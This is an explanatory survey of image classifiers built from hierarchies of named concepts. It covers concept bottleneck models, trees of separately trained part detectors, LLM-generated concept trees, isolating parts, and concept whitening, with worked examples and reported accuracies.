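# Image classifiers built from hierarchies of human-readable concepts

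## Concepts, sub-concepts and units in a classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as bird species or grades of arthritis. Most classifiers today are neural networks trained on labelled examples, and the numbers they compute along the way usually have no names. Some researchers in interpretability, the study of what such networks learn and how they compute, build classifiers in which individual internal numbers stand for concepts a person can name ("dog", "petal") and broad concepts connect to narrower ones. A user could then see why the classifier chose a class and correct it where it went wrong. The idea comes from vision, where anyone can check a concept by looking at the picture. It is much less clear whether the approach could work for something like a mathematical problem.

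### From pixels to class scores

A colour picture enters the network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel, and passes through a series of layers. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studies a classifier that is a convolutional network. Each neuron in this network multiplies the outputs of neurons in the previous layer by learned weights, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero (ReLU). The network applies the same small set of weights across the whole picture, so a single detector, or channel, produces a map with one value per position. Vision transformers, the main alternative, divide the picture into patches and can combine information from all of them in every layer.

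A unit is one neuron, one channel or one coordinate of a layer, and its activation is the number or map it produces for a picture. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined VGG-16, a convolutional network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. One of its units had high activations on aeroplanes, although no training label named aeroplanes as objects. On a separate collection of photographs, a threshold on that unit's peak activation distinguished aeroplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

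A picture's features are the activations of a late layer, and the backbone is the part of the network that produces them. A final layer scores each class by taking a weighted sum of the features, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

### Three relations that share the name "hierarchy"

Here, a concept is a property that a person can name and judge present or absent in an image. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) represents a concept as a function from images to numbers between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). This definition distinguishes a concept from a unit, whose activation is at best an estimate of the concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for any distinct and reusable piece of information, whether or not people have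 a term for it. If networks rely on concepts that people have no term for, a hierarchy of named concepts will leave them out.

A sub-concept is a narrower concept that depends on a parent. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) gives the example of "contains onions", which can be true only if "contains vegetables" is true. But papers use "hierarchy" for at least three relations, which support different inferences.

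A border collie is a *kind of* dog, so the child concept (border collie) implies the parent (dog). If the list of breeds is complete, a dog in the picture also implies that one of the breeds is there. A petal is *part of* a flower, but neither inference is reliable for parts, because petals can lie on a tablecloth without a flower and a closed bud may show no separate petals. The arrangement of the parts also matters, since a heap of wheels and windows is not a car. A striped wing is a *detail of* a wing. Stripes on a wing imply a wing, but a wing can be plain, and when the wing is out of view, there is no sensible answer to whether it is striped.

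These differences affect design. The model of Hill and colleagues uses the probability of the most likely sub-concept as one estimate of the parent's probability, assuming that the parent can be present only if one of its sub-concepts is. This assumption holds for vegetables if the list of sub-concepts includes every vegetable in the pictures. But if petals were treated as a sub-concept of flowers, the same rule would count a closed bud as not being a flower.

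### Depth, order and computation

There is some evidence that the order of a network's layers reflects a hierarchy of concepts. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) labelled neurons in four vision transformers and found that colours dominate the first layer and have almost disappeared by the last, where objects and living things are far more common. In VGG-16, Bau and colleagues matched units in the last convolutional layer to 51 object classes and 22 object parts, and units two layers earlier to 28 object classes and 25 parts.

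This tendency has exceptions. Among the concepts that *FaCT* (2025) shows for one network, "Small animal legs" comes from an early layer and "Red Surface" from a late one. The order of concepts is a fact about the world or about language, so border collies are dogs however the network is wired. This order can also appear in a model's geometry without the model computing parent concepts from their children. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) looks for vector representations in which child concepts cluster around their parent and the step from parent to child is at right angles to the parent's own vector. Vectors could satisfy both conditions even if no activation for "dog" ever depended on one for "border collie".

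A claim of decomposition depends mainly on whether the network computes the parent concept from its sub-concepts. Olah and colleagues found a clear case in InceptionV1, another convolutional classifier. A car unit in a middle layer uses earlier units to detect windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. Bau and colleagues found similar evidence for whole classes by forcing units to output zero. The four units whose removal most reduced accuracy on "ski resort" matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without them, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, with chance at 50%.

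Some designs compute concepts in both directions, from parent to sub-concepts and back. For a parent such as "contains fruit", the model of Hill and colleagues first forms a preliminary concept embedding (a vector, rather than a single number, that represents one concept). It derives embeddings for apples and pears from that vector, then uses them to compute the parent's final probability and embedding. *Digging Deeper* (2026) extends the scheme to more levels. The parent's final value depends on its sub-concepts, but these are derived from the parent's preliminary embedding, so they are not independent parts in the way that wheels and windows are parts of a car. A practical test for any design is to change a sub-concept's activation by hand; if the parent's activation doesn't change, the hierarchy exists only in the labels.

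### Why an ordinary unit need not match one concept

The aeroplane unit responds to a single concept, but some units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated ones. InceptionV1 also contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues generated pictures that maximise the neuron's activation to check whether these shared some trait. The pictures showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but nothing common to them. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) describes a more recent example, in a model that handles both images and text, which responds to circles, squares, pink and red.

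The leading explanation is superposition, meaning that a layer stores more features (separate pieces of information) than it has units. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) sets out the pigeonhole argument that when features outnumber units, not every feature can have its own unit.

Concepts can share a unit because most concepts are absent from most pictures. Suppose a number h stores the strength of "cat" minus the strength of "car". A later unit that computes ReLU(h) recovers "cat" exactly when there is no car, and one that computes ReLU(−h) recovers "car" when there is no cat. When both appear at equal strength, h is zero and both are lost. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the general result for two features in one dimension: as the features become rarer, the error of a ReLU readout approaches zero, while every linear readout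 leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. InceptionV1 seems to share units in the same way. Olah and colleagues found that, one layer after the clean car unit, the car signal is spread over several units that mostly respond to dogs.

Having too few units for the number of features is probably not the only reason that single units respond to several features. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) lists two other possible causes. The network may store features along separate directions that do not line up with its units, or noise during training may encourage it to spread each feature over several units as a safeguard. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) reports polysemantic neurons in a trained network with fewer features than neurons, and suggests that training finds overlapping arrangements because they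 far outnumber those without overlap. If that is right, widening a layer would not by itself produce readable units.

### Explaining a finished network or training a readable one

One response is to explain the network after it has been trained. Researchers label existing units with concepts, or train a probe, a small classifier that reads a concept from a combination of units. They can also split a channel that responds to several concepts into channels that each respond to one, as Hesse and colleagues (2025) do in work summarised in *Spectral Superposition* (2026). The alternative is to train the network from the start so that chosen units respond to chosen concepts.

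Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, used photographs of birds to compare probes on an ordinary network with units trained on concept labels. The probes got 9% of the labels wrong, and the trained units got 3% wrong. A probe can also find a combination of neurons that predicts "red wing" without showing how to alter that concept alone. However, as Barez and colleagues point out, training for readability requires the designer to fix the concepts in advance, so the model cannot discover one that nobody thought of, and accuracy suffers when the list omits something useful. The two approaches also overlap, since *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes methods that convert a layer of an already trained network into a layer of named concepts.

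Both approaches need concept labels and a way to measure agreement with them. CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures from the internet, places images and text in the same space, so a program can score any picture against a phrase such as "striped wing" without hand-made labels. A common measure for a concept detector is ROC-AUC, the chance that it scores a random picture with the concept above a random picture without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect).

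### The concept bottleneck model

The basic readable design predicts the concepts first and then the class from the concepts alone. Programs for recognising faces and animals already worked this way in 2009, but neural networks that went straight from pixels to class soon overtook them. Koh and colleagues revived the idea in 2020 with modern networks, under the name concept bottleneck model. It has two stages:

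c = g(x), y = f(c)

Here x is the picture, g is a backbone that ends in one unit per concept, c is the list of concept activations, and f, often just one layer of weights, turns that list into class scores. The training pictures need concept labels as well as class labels. Designers can train g and f separately, or g first and then f on its outputs, or both together by minimising a joint loss over all pictures i and concepts j:

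L = Σᵢ [ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ]

L_Y penalises a wrong class, L_C penalises a wrong concept, and λ sets the weight of concept errors relative to class errors. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network whose middle units need not represent the concepts. A very large λ gives the same result as training g first. At intermediate values, class errors also influence the concept units, so their activations can carry extra information about the class (leakage).

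The joint model misclassified 19.9% of pictures in a dataset of 200 bird species with 112 attributes, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network and 24.0% for a model whose stages were trained separately. It did slightly better than the ordinary network on knee x-rays, using ten clinical concepts. However, Koh and colleagues simplified the bird labels by giving every training bird of a species the same attributes.

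The bottleneck lets a person intervene by overwriting a concept's value, after which the model recomputes its answer. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bird whose striped chest the model has missed. The version below uses the study's two sparrow species and three of its concepts, with invented numbers. The photograph shows a Savannah sparrow.

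| Concept | Activation | Weight for Savannah | Weight for Le Conte's |
|---|---|---|---|
| striped chest | 0.1 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| white throat | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| warm-coloured chest | 0.6 | −1.5 | 2.0 |

The Savannah score is 0.2 + 0.8 − 0.9 = 0.1. The Le Conte's score is −0.1 − 0.4 + 1.2 = 0.7, so the model wrongly predicts Le Conte's. A user who can see the stripes sets "striped chest" to 1. The scores become 2.0 + 0.8 − 0.9 = 1.9 and −1.0 − 0.4 + 1.2 = −0.2, and the prediction changes to Savannah. If the user had raised "white throat" to 1 instead, the scores would have been 0.3 and 0.6, and the model would still have predicted Le Conte's.

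The choice of which concept to correct matters in real models too. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) found that a well-informed choice could reduce the task error by more than ten times as much as the existing baseline did, for the same number of corrections. The effect of an intervention also depends on how the model was trained. On the x-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the typical error in the arthritis grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. But in a model trained with a very small λ, putting in the true concept values slightly increased the error, because the units no longer closely matched the concepts they were labelled with.

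Those corrections came from the dataset's own labels, and human users are less reliable. In two studies with 705 participants, one on birds and one on fraudulent emails, Bogani and colleagues found that bottleneck models improved people's accuracy only when the task felt difficult, the concepts were easy to identify, and people used the controls.

The basic model also has no hierarchy. "Striped chest" and "warm-coloured chest" both describe a chest, but the sparrow model has no unit for "chest", and correcting one of the two does not change the other. Koh and colleagues partly addressed this by correcting related attributes together, so that one answer about a bird's wing colour set both "red wing" and "black wing". This grouping existed only in the correction procedure, not in the network.

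## Assembling a classifier from separately trained part detectors

A concept bottleneck model trains all its concept units on one shared backbone. A more literal way to build a hierarchy is to write down a tree of parts, train a small detector for each part, and train another small network to combine their outputs. Each piece then performs one task, and a person can inspect or replace it without changing the rest.

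### A flower made of petals, disk, leaf and stem

Segerie and Gédéon built a small example of this design for *Constructability* (2024), a post about assembling AI systems from pieces that people can review. They chose a class consisting mostly of daisies from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In their tree, a flower head has petals and a disk (its round centre), and the whole flower has a flower head, a leaf and a stem. They based this on the car unit in InceptionV1, which Olah and colleagues had traced back to detectors for windows and wheels. Segerie and Gédéon wanted to know whether people could build such a circuit on purpose.

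They cut the photographs into segments with Segment Anything, which outlines the regions of a picture. They had hoped to use a language model to sort the segments into petals, disks, leaves and stems, but Claude and LLaVA, which both accept pictures, were too unreliable, so they sorted the segments by hand. They then trained one small convolutional network per part. Every training example showed a single segment against a black background, so the petal detector was never trained on pictures of petals on a flower. Finally, they trained a single convolution to recognise flower heads from the petal and disk detectors, and combined flower head, leaf and stem in the same way.

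| Detector | Input | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| petal | picture | 960 | about 90% |
| disk | picture | 960 | about 90% |
| leaf | picture | 960 | about 90% |
| stem | picture | 960 | about 90% |
| flower head | petal, disk | 25 | 85% |
| whole class | flower head, leaf, stem | 25 | 76% |

The 76% comes from a test with equal numbers of pictures with and without the flower, so guessing would give 50%. An ordinary network with three convolutional layers and about 1,000 parameters reached 92%. The tree did worse even though its six networks have about 3,900 parameters in total. Accumulated errors probably explain much of the gap. If the flower head, leaf and stem detectors made independent mistakes, all three would be right on only 0.85 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 69% of pictures.

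More encouragingly, Segerie and Gédéon replaced the petal detector with another one, trained from a different random start on slightly different data, and saw no noticeable drop in accuracy. Such a swap would normally fail in an ordinary network, because a unit in one training run has no fixed counterpart in the next. But the two petal detectors learned from similar segments, so they could have learned the same mistake. For example, the swap would have worked just as well if both responded to any long white oval.

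### Better detectors, and where the parts are

A larger system suggests that using a tree of parts need not reduce accuracy. In *Explainable Part-Based Vehicle Classifier with Spatial Awareness*, Caduff, Zahn and colleagues (2026) sorted roadside pictures into 19 kinds of vehicle using 16 named parts, such as "wheel", "front bus" and "load tank". Before training the part detector, they checked that all 19 kinds could in principle be told apart by these parts. One network detects all the parts, and a simple classifier, trained separately, uses the detections to predict the kind of vehicle. The system reached 98.6% accuracy, against 98.3% for a convolutional network trained to predict the class directly from pixels.

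The task is easier than finding daisies in ImageNet because the cameras are fixed and software corrects each view so that the vehicles appear from the side at the same scale. The detector had precision and recall above 96% for every part, while the petal detector had about 90% accuracy. When the system failed, the cause was often easy to find. For example, it mistook an articulated tipper truck for an ordinary articulated truck because the detector had identified the tall trough as a box-shaped load.

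An earlier version of the vehicle classifier was a decision tree that asked which parts were present, along with some measurements of the wheels. It was nearly as accurate (98.5%) but fragile. Caduff and colleagues lowered the detector's threshold from 0.5 to 0.001, so that it reported many parts that were not there, and the tree's accuracy fell to 92.9%. The newer version also takes account of position. For each part and each kind of vehicle on which it can occur, it computes

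P = (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢLᵢ

Here sᵢ is the detector's confidence in detection i, Lᵢ measures from 0 to 1 how close the detection is to the part's usual place on that kind of vehicle, and n is the number of such parts expected. A weighted sum of these scores gives the class. At the lowest threshold this version still reached 98.6%, and it reached 98.0% when the researchers raised the confidence of every detection to at least 0.5.

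The flower tree contains no information about the position of the parts or the number and colour of the petals, though its combining layer may have learned some of the parts' arrangement. Segerie and Gédéon found that the detectors did not combine well with max or average pooling, which reduces a detector's map to its highest or average value. This may be because pooling discards where in the picture the detector responded.

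### When the combining layer compensates for a bad part

A tree of detectors can also classify images correctly for the wrong reasons. Gédéon described an example in the comments on the Manifund proposal *Investigating constructability as a safer approach to machine-learning*. One part detector in the flower prototype had "learned the wrong task", and the layer above it had adapted. Gédéon and Segerie corrected the fault, but overall accuracy might not have revealed it.

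The combining layer can compensate even for a petal detector that is wrong on every picture. Suppose the layer computes wp + b, where p is the original detector's output between 0 and 1. If we replace that detector with one that outputs 1 − p, and training changes the weight to −w and the constant to b + w, the layer computes −w(1 − p) + b + w = wp + b, exactly as before. The classifier would make the same predictions, even though the new detector would fail any direct test on petals. A detector that responded to something else associated with daisies, such as grass, could also be useful to the combining layer.

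As a remedy, Gédéon proposed writing the combining layer in plain code that a person can review, such as a rule that looks for a "disk surrounded by lots of petal". Such a rule has no weights to adjust, so Gédéon expected that the classifier could perform well only if each detector correctly detected its own part. The prototype did not test this idea. The proposal would have extended the method to five ImageNet classes, but Manifund lists it as not funded.

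### Trees of parts and attributes from a language model

Writing a tree by hand is practical for one flower but not for hundreds of classes. *LLM-based Hierarchical Concept Decomposition for Interpretable Fine-Grained Image Classification* (Qu and Yatskar, 2024) uses the language model GPT-4 to write the trees. For a domain such as dogs, GPT-4 first lists the visible parts and their sub-parts (head, mouth, tongue). It then gives each part three to seven attributes, such as shape and colour, and fills in their values for every breed. A program turns each path through the tree into a phrase, and CLIP scores the picture against all the phrases.

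The system then trains one linear classifier per part. The "ear" classifier, for example, predicts the breed from the ear phrases alone. The system then picks the breed with the highest total probability across all the parts. Qu and Yatskar tested this on six datasets, using 20 subclasses from each. The table compares the results with those of a linear classifier on CLIP's image features, which has no named concepts, and of LaBo, an earlier method that uses an unstructured list of phrases from GPT-3.

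| Dataset | Part classifiers | CLIP image features | LaBo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 78.3% | 79.8% | 73.6% |
| Birds | 87.1% | 88.2% | 81.9% |
| Cars | 97.4% | 97.3% | – |
| Dogs | 92.7% | 90.6% | – |
| Flowers | 97.6% | 98.5% | 95.5% |
| Food | 96.6% | 95.3% | 93.1% |

Using named parts therefore reduces accuracy little or not at all. But accuracy depends a good deal on how the votes are combined. On cars, adding up probabilities gave 97.4%, a simple majority vote gave 93.8%, and learned weights for the attributes gave only 69.9%. Qu and Yatskar also tried scoring each large part as the average over its sub-parts, which is closer to a real hierarchy. With a single linear classifier, this reduced accuracy on cars from 91.3% at the level of attributes to 82.3% at the level of the largest parts, but made almost no difference on food. The final system uses the hierarchy to organise the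 phrases but not to compute the result, so the votes for "head" and "mouth" are counted side by side, and the vote for "head" does not depend on the vote for "mouth".

The trees leave out how parts are arranged, and they give all subclasses of a domain the same parts and attributes, with only the values differing. They also can't record that a part is out of view, which matters in Qu and Yatskar's own demonstration on a photograph of a dandelion. The "nectary" classifier predicted dandelion with a probability of 1.0, though nectaries are tiny glands deep inside the florets that no ordinary photograph shows. The "petal" classifier predicted tulip, though the petals are in plain view.

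A likely explanation is that none of these classifiers isolates a part of the image. CLIP summarises the whole picture as one vector and compares it with every phrase, so a phrase about nectaries can score well because the picture as a whole looks like a dandelion. With 20 subclasses and three to seven attributes, each part classifier receives roughly 60 to 140 such scores, which may be enough to identify the flower from its general appearance. *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees* (2025) supports this explanation with its finding that CLIP prioritises the name of a class over details such as "fluffy tails". Qu and Yatskar saw a similar effect with a single linear classifier, where adding the breed's name to each phrase raised accuracy on dogs from 82.9% to 91.2%. They did not study whether people found the trees correct or useful.

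CLIP's image features contain information about parts. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala and colleagues, 2025) examined language models that receive CLIP's features patch by patch, and found that they could usually identify an animal's ear or tail from the patches that covered it. But blocking those patches from exchanging information with the rest of the picture, in both CLIP and the language model, made most parts much harder to identify, which indicates that much of a network's information about a part comes from the part's surroundings.

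Language models can also write trees of questions, which another model answers one at a time from the root to a single class. *MYOPIA* (Mesabah, Elmansoury and colleagues, 2026) compared this with asking for the class directly, using three models and four datasets. The tree did worse in all 12 combinations. With GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 71.1% to 57.7% on traffic signs and from 91.5% to 34.6% on handwritten digits. One wrong answer excludes the correct class, so five questions answered with 90% accuracy each would lead to the right class only 59% of the time. In Qu and Yatskar's system, by contrast, the other parts outvoted the mistaken petal classifier.

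Mesabah and colleagues also found that the models answered the questions 9.5 to 13.8 points more accurately when given the class name than when given the picture. A language model can easily write a tree that is true of a class but hard to apply to a photograph. The three models tested are no longer current, and newer ones may well answer more questions correctly. But in a tree without backtracking, any remaining error would still lead to the wrong class.

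### Showing each detector only its own part

In late 2026, two groups tried to make sure that the evidence for a part comes from that part. *What You See Is What You Certify* (Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues, 2026) uses computer-generated birds whose species differ only in their combination of five parts, such as beak, wing and tail. A written table lists each species' parts. The system names a species only if the parts it has read rule out all the others, and otherwise abstains. The table resembles Gédéon's remedy because training cannot alter it to suit a faulty detector.

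The researchers trained several versions on 40 species and tested them on 10 others, which combined familiar parts in new ways. A bottleneck model that identified all five parts together from the whole picture named the wrong species in 93% of the cases where it gave an answer. It identified parts almost perfectly on the training species, but got only 26% of tails right on the new ones. During training, a particular beak had usually appeared with a particular tail, and the model often predicted the usual pairing instead of the part actually shown. So a fixed, readable combining rule does not guarantee that the model identifies each part from how that part looks, even when accuracy on familiar classes is good.

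Training a separate network for each part was not enough either. When each network received the whole picture, 33% of the answers were wrong. The error rate fell to 0.4% when each network received only a crop of its own part, with everything else greyed out, and this version also answered more often (52% of pictures, against 32%). A single network that read the five crops one at a time did nearly as well, with an error rate of 0.9%. The detector's input therefore mattered much more than whether it had its own weights. Better labels also helped. The error rate of the separate whole-picture networks dropped to 5.6% when the researchers trained them only on visible parts and ignored their readings of parts that a locating program could not find.

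Cropping reduced accuracy on familiar species to 60.5%, compared with 69.6% for the joint bottleneck model. On photographs of real traffic signs in new combinations, the cropped system got 67% of its answers wrong, mostly because it misread the pictogram. The joint model got 99.8% wrong, but the cropped system's error rate is still too high to be useful in practice. Even with cropping, a detector can learn the wrong property of the right part. The flower prototype trained its detectors on isolated segments, and one of them still learned the wrong task.

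In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) measured how much existing part-based classifiers depend on context. They took vision transformers that explain a decision by pointing to image regions, and made them process those regions separately. On 200 species of real birds, the accuracy of one well-known design, ProtoPNet, fell from 82.9% to 42.6%, and retraining raised it only to 54.3%. Their own model processes six parts separately from the start, then sums a score for each part and each pair of parts. It reached 91.9%, against 92.6% for the same model with information flowing freely between parts. With a strong enough backbone, isolating the parts lowered accuracy by less than one point on this dataset.

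This model also passed a stricter swap test than the flower prototype. Tomczyk and colleagues replaced a part of the picture with the same part from another class, rather than exchanging one detector for another. On the datasets of closely related classes, the score for the new part favoured the class it came from in 57% to 80% of cases and the original class in at most 0.5%, while the scores for the other parts barely changed. The model divides its six parts into 16 sub-parts, but only the six larger parts and their pairs contribute to the class score. Adding the sub-parts made the finer divisions match bird anatomy more closely but left accuracy unchanged. The model finds both levels without labels, so a person has to look at the regions to decide which one is the wing.

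## Training the units of a layer to stand for concepts

Part-based classifiers separate concepts by giving each its own network or its own crop of the image. Another approach trains a single network end to end and constrains one layer so that particular units respond to particular concepts. One simple constraint is competition between units.

### Units that compete within a group

Li, Jia and Wang (2016), in *Automatic Discoveries of Physical and Semantic Concepts via Association Priors*, asked whether a network trained only on broad classes would also form units for narrower ones. They used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, grouped into 20 superclasses of five. The layer before the output had 100 units in 20 groups, one group per superclass, and the highest activation in each group was that superclass's score. They trained the network with only superclass labels.

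The competition is part of the activation function, so the loss needs no extra penalty. If aᵢ is the input to unit i, its activation is

hᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / (1 + Σₖ exp(aₖ))

where the sum runs over the units of the same group. The 1 in the denominator allows all five units to stay near zero when the superclass is absent. Otherwise, raising one unit's input lowers the activations of the other four. If two units have equally strong inputs, neither can exceed 0.5, and the superclass score can't either, so training favours one clear winner per picture. But the formula doesn't determine how the five units divide the pictures among themselves. They could split them by background colour as easily as by subclass.

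Li and colleagues matched units to subclasses after training. For each test picture, they looked only at the five units of its correct superclass and recorded the picture's subclass under the unit with the highest activation. They then named each unit after the subclass recorded most often under it. The named units classified 43.96% of test pictures correctly, compared with 22.47% for the same network without competition and 20% for guessing within the superclass. A network in the style of AlexNet, an older design, reached 50.31% when trained on the subclass labels.

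The matching used the subclass labels of the test pictures and took the superclass as given, and Li and colleagues do not report how often the network got the superclass right. Their scoring rule is also unclear. On a second dataset, with 66 subclasses in 10 superclasses, the network scored 35.40% with competition and 9.83% without. Guessing would score 17.33%. A majority vote counted on the same pictures would score at least about 15%, which is more than 9.83%, so the final score may also have counted wrong superclasses as errors. If so, the comparison with guessing understates the result.

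This design does compute the parent from its sub-concepts, since the superclass score is the maximum of five activations. However, the designer has to choose the number of units per group, and here it equalled the true number of subclasses. Competition also produces contrasts unrelated to kinds of object. Li and colleagues put units in pairs in the first layer of another network, and a detector for vertical edges tended to be paired with one for horizontal edges.

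### Concept whitening

In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) decide in advance which unit should represent which concept. Their module replaces batch normalisation, a common layer that centres and rescales each channel separately. The module transforms a layer's activation vector z in three steps, after which each coordinate, or axis, is a unit that can represent one concept.

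The module first subtracts μ, the average activation vector. If all the vectors lie far from zero, the directions from zero to any two concepts are nearly the same, and centring removes this effect.

It then multiplies the result by a matrix W that satisfies WᵀW = Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This step, called whitening, shrinks the directions in which activations vary a lot and stretches those in which they vary little, so that every axis has variance 1 and no two axes are correlated.

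Finally, it multiplies by Qᵀ, where Q is a rotation. The axes stay uncorrelated because (QᵀW)ᵀ(QᵀW) = WᵀQQᵀW = WᵀW. Many rotations are therefore equally acceptable, and the module learns the one that best lines up the axes with example pictures:

maximise Σⱼ (1/nⱼ) Σᵢ qⱼᵀW(zᵢⱼ − μ), subject to QᵀQ = I

Here qⱼ is the column of Q that defines axis j, and zᵢⱼ is the activation vector of the i-th of nⱼ pictures of concept j.

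An invented example with two channels shows the effect of each step. The activations have mean (10, 10), variance 5 in each channel and covariance 3. Subtracting the mean gives centred activations (a, b), whitening turns these into ((a + b)/4, (a − b)/2), and a 45-degree rotation then aligns the axes.

| Stage | Average for "bed" | Average for "aeroplane" | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | (13, 11) | (11, 13) | 0.99 |
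| centred | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | 0.60 |
| whitened | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 |
| rotated | (0, 1.41) | (1.41, 0) | 0 |

Training alternates between two objectives. Most steps improve classification with Q fixed, and after every 20 batches one step adjusts Q alone. The concept pictures can come from a different dataset than the one used for classification. Chen and colleagues trained networks to recognise 365 kinds of scene but took their concepts from COCO, a collection of photographs with everyday objects marked, and cropped each picture to the object.

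The module had little effect on accuracy. After one more pass over the training data, the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, went from 54.7% to 54.9%, and that of the smaller ResNet18 from 54.5% to 53.9%. In ResNet18, the average cosine similarity between the layer's vectors for pictures of different concepts fell from 0.74 to 0.05. Adding a loss that trained ordinary units to detect the same concepts left the similarity at about 0.74, so a unit can learn to detect a concept while the vectors for different concepts still point in similar directions.

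An axis can only represent what its layer has already computed. The "airplane" axis had a ROC-AUC of 0.993 in the 16th layer but 0.818 in the second, where the pictures with the highest activations mostly showed white or grey objects on a blue background.

Even in a suitable layer, an axis with a high ROC-AUC for its own concept can also carry information about other concepts. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a whitened network to judge whether a handwritten digit was below 4. They aligned one axis with "is a 1" and another with "is a 2", but aligned none with "is a 3". The network passed all three purity checks from the original work, yet any of the three concepts could be predicted from any axis.

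Mahinpei and colleagues give two reasons. The checks reduce each axis's map to a single number, while later layers receive the whole map. Also, uncorrelated activations can still depend on each other. For example, if x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, its correlation with x² is zero, even though x determines x².

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, measured this stray information in several kinds of model. They trained small networks to predict every concept from each unit, then compared the results with how well the true concept labels predict one another. On synthetic data, whitened axes contained at least as much stray information as the units of methods that use no concept labels. Concept bottleneck models contained the least.

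### Why whitening conflicts with a hierarchy

Uncorrelated axes suit largely unrelated concepts, such as aeroplanes and beds. But a parent concept and its sub-concept are always correlated, unless one of them is present in every picture or in none. Suppose half of all pictures contain vegetables and a fifth contain onions. The covariance of the two labels is 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and their correlation is 0.1/(0.5 × 0.4) = 0.5. Whitening sets the correlation between their axes to zero, so they cannot both match their labels exactly.

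For a single pair the damage is small, since each axis can still have a correlation of 0.97 with its label. The damage is much greater when the list of sub-concepts is complete. If every picture of vegetables shows exactly one kind, the label "vegetable" is the sum of the labels for the kinds, so an axis uncorrelated with every kind is also uncorrelated with "vegetable". The more closely the other axes match the kinds, the less closely the "vegetable" axis can match its own label.

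Chen and colleagues recognized the difficulty with related concepts such as "airplane" and "sky". They suggested replacing single axes with groups of axes, allowing correlation within a group but not between groups.

Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification*, instead kept one axis for every concept, including parents, and changed the rule for choosing the rotation:

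maximise Σᵢ (qᵢ + (1/Nᵢ) Σ_c q_c)ᵀmᵢ, subject to QᵀQ = I

Here mᵢ is the average whitened vector for pictures of concept i, and c runs over its Nᵢ children. Concepts without children have only the first term. The rule favours a rotation in which pictures of apples activate the "apple" axis and, less strongly, the axes for Melrose, Fuji and Golden apples. Inferring the variety from "apple" is less reliable than the reverse, since an apple need not be a Melrose. No term makes pictures of Melrose apples activate the "apple" axis. The axes also remain uncorrelated, so the conflict remains.

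Another loss keeps pictures of sibling concepts, such as two kinds of apple, a minimum distance apart, but closer to each other than to pictures of "cousins", concepts whose parents are siblings.

Dai and colleagues tested the method on 9,173 pictures of 21 agricultural classes. Accuracy was 69.5%, compared with 69.3% for ordinary concept whitening, but both figures varied by more than three points over five runs. The evidence for the hierarchy is mostly visual. On a two-dimensional map of the activations, the three kinds of apple lay close together, whereas ordinary whitening scattered them among other fruit. Dai and colleagues do not report purity scores.

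### A group of axes for each parent

Barton, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Granularity Concept Whitening for Neural Network Interpretability*, avoid the conflict by giving the parent no axis of its own. The parent "nape", for example, is a set of axes, or subspace. Some of these axes have labels, such as "red nape", and others are free. Pictures with a sub-concept label pull their own axis towards them, as in ordinary concept whitening. For a picture known only to show a nape, the objective adds

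λ maxⱼ∈S qⱼᵀW(z − μ)

where S is the set of nape axes and λ sets the weight of this term. Only the nape axis with the highest activation moves towards the picture. If none of the labelled axes fits, a free axis can win and gradually specialise.

Barton and colleagues tested this by labelling black, green, red and white napes by colour but blue ones only as "nape". The free axis came to respond to blue-naped birds. This is encouraging, though it rests on the eight pictures with the highest activations in one subspace. The same inspection revealed a fault in the labelled "green nape" axis, where several of the top pictures showed birds in front of green foliage.

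All axes remain uncorrelated, including those of sibling concepts, so this is stricter than the grouping Chen and colleagues suggested. The parent concept has no activation unless someone computes one, for instance by taking the maximum over its axes, and nothing makes the later layers treat those axes as a group. The hierarchy therefore determines which axes can represent a sub-concept, but the network does not compute "nape" from "red nape" and "blue nape".

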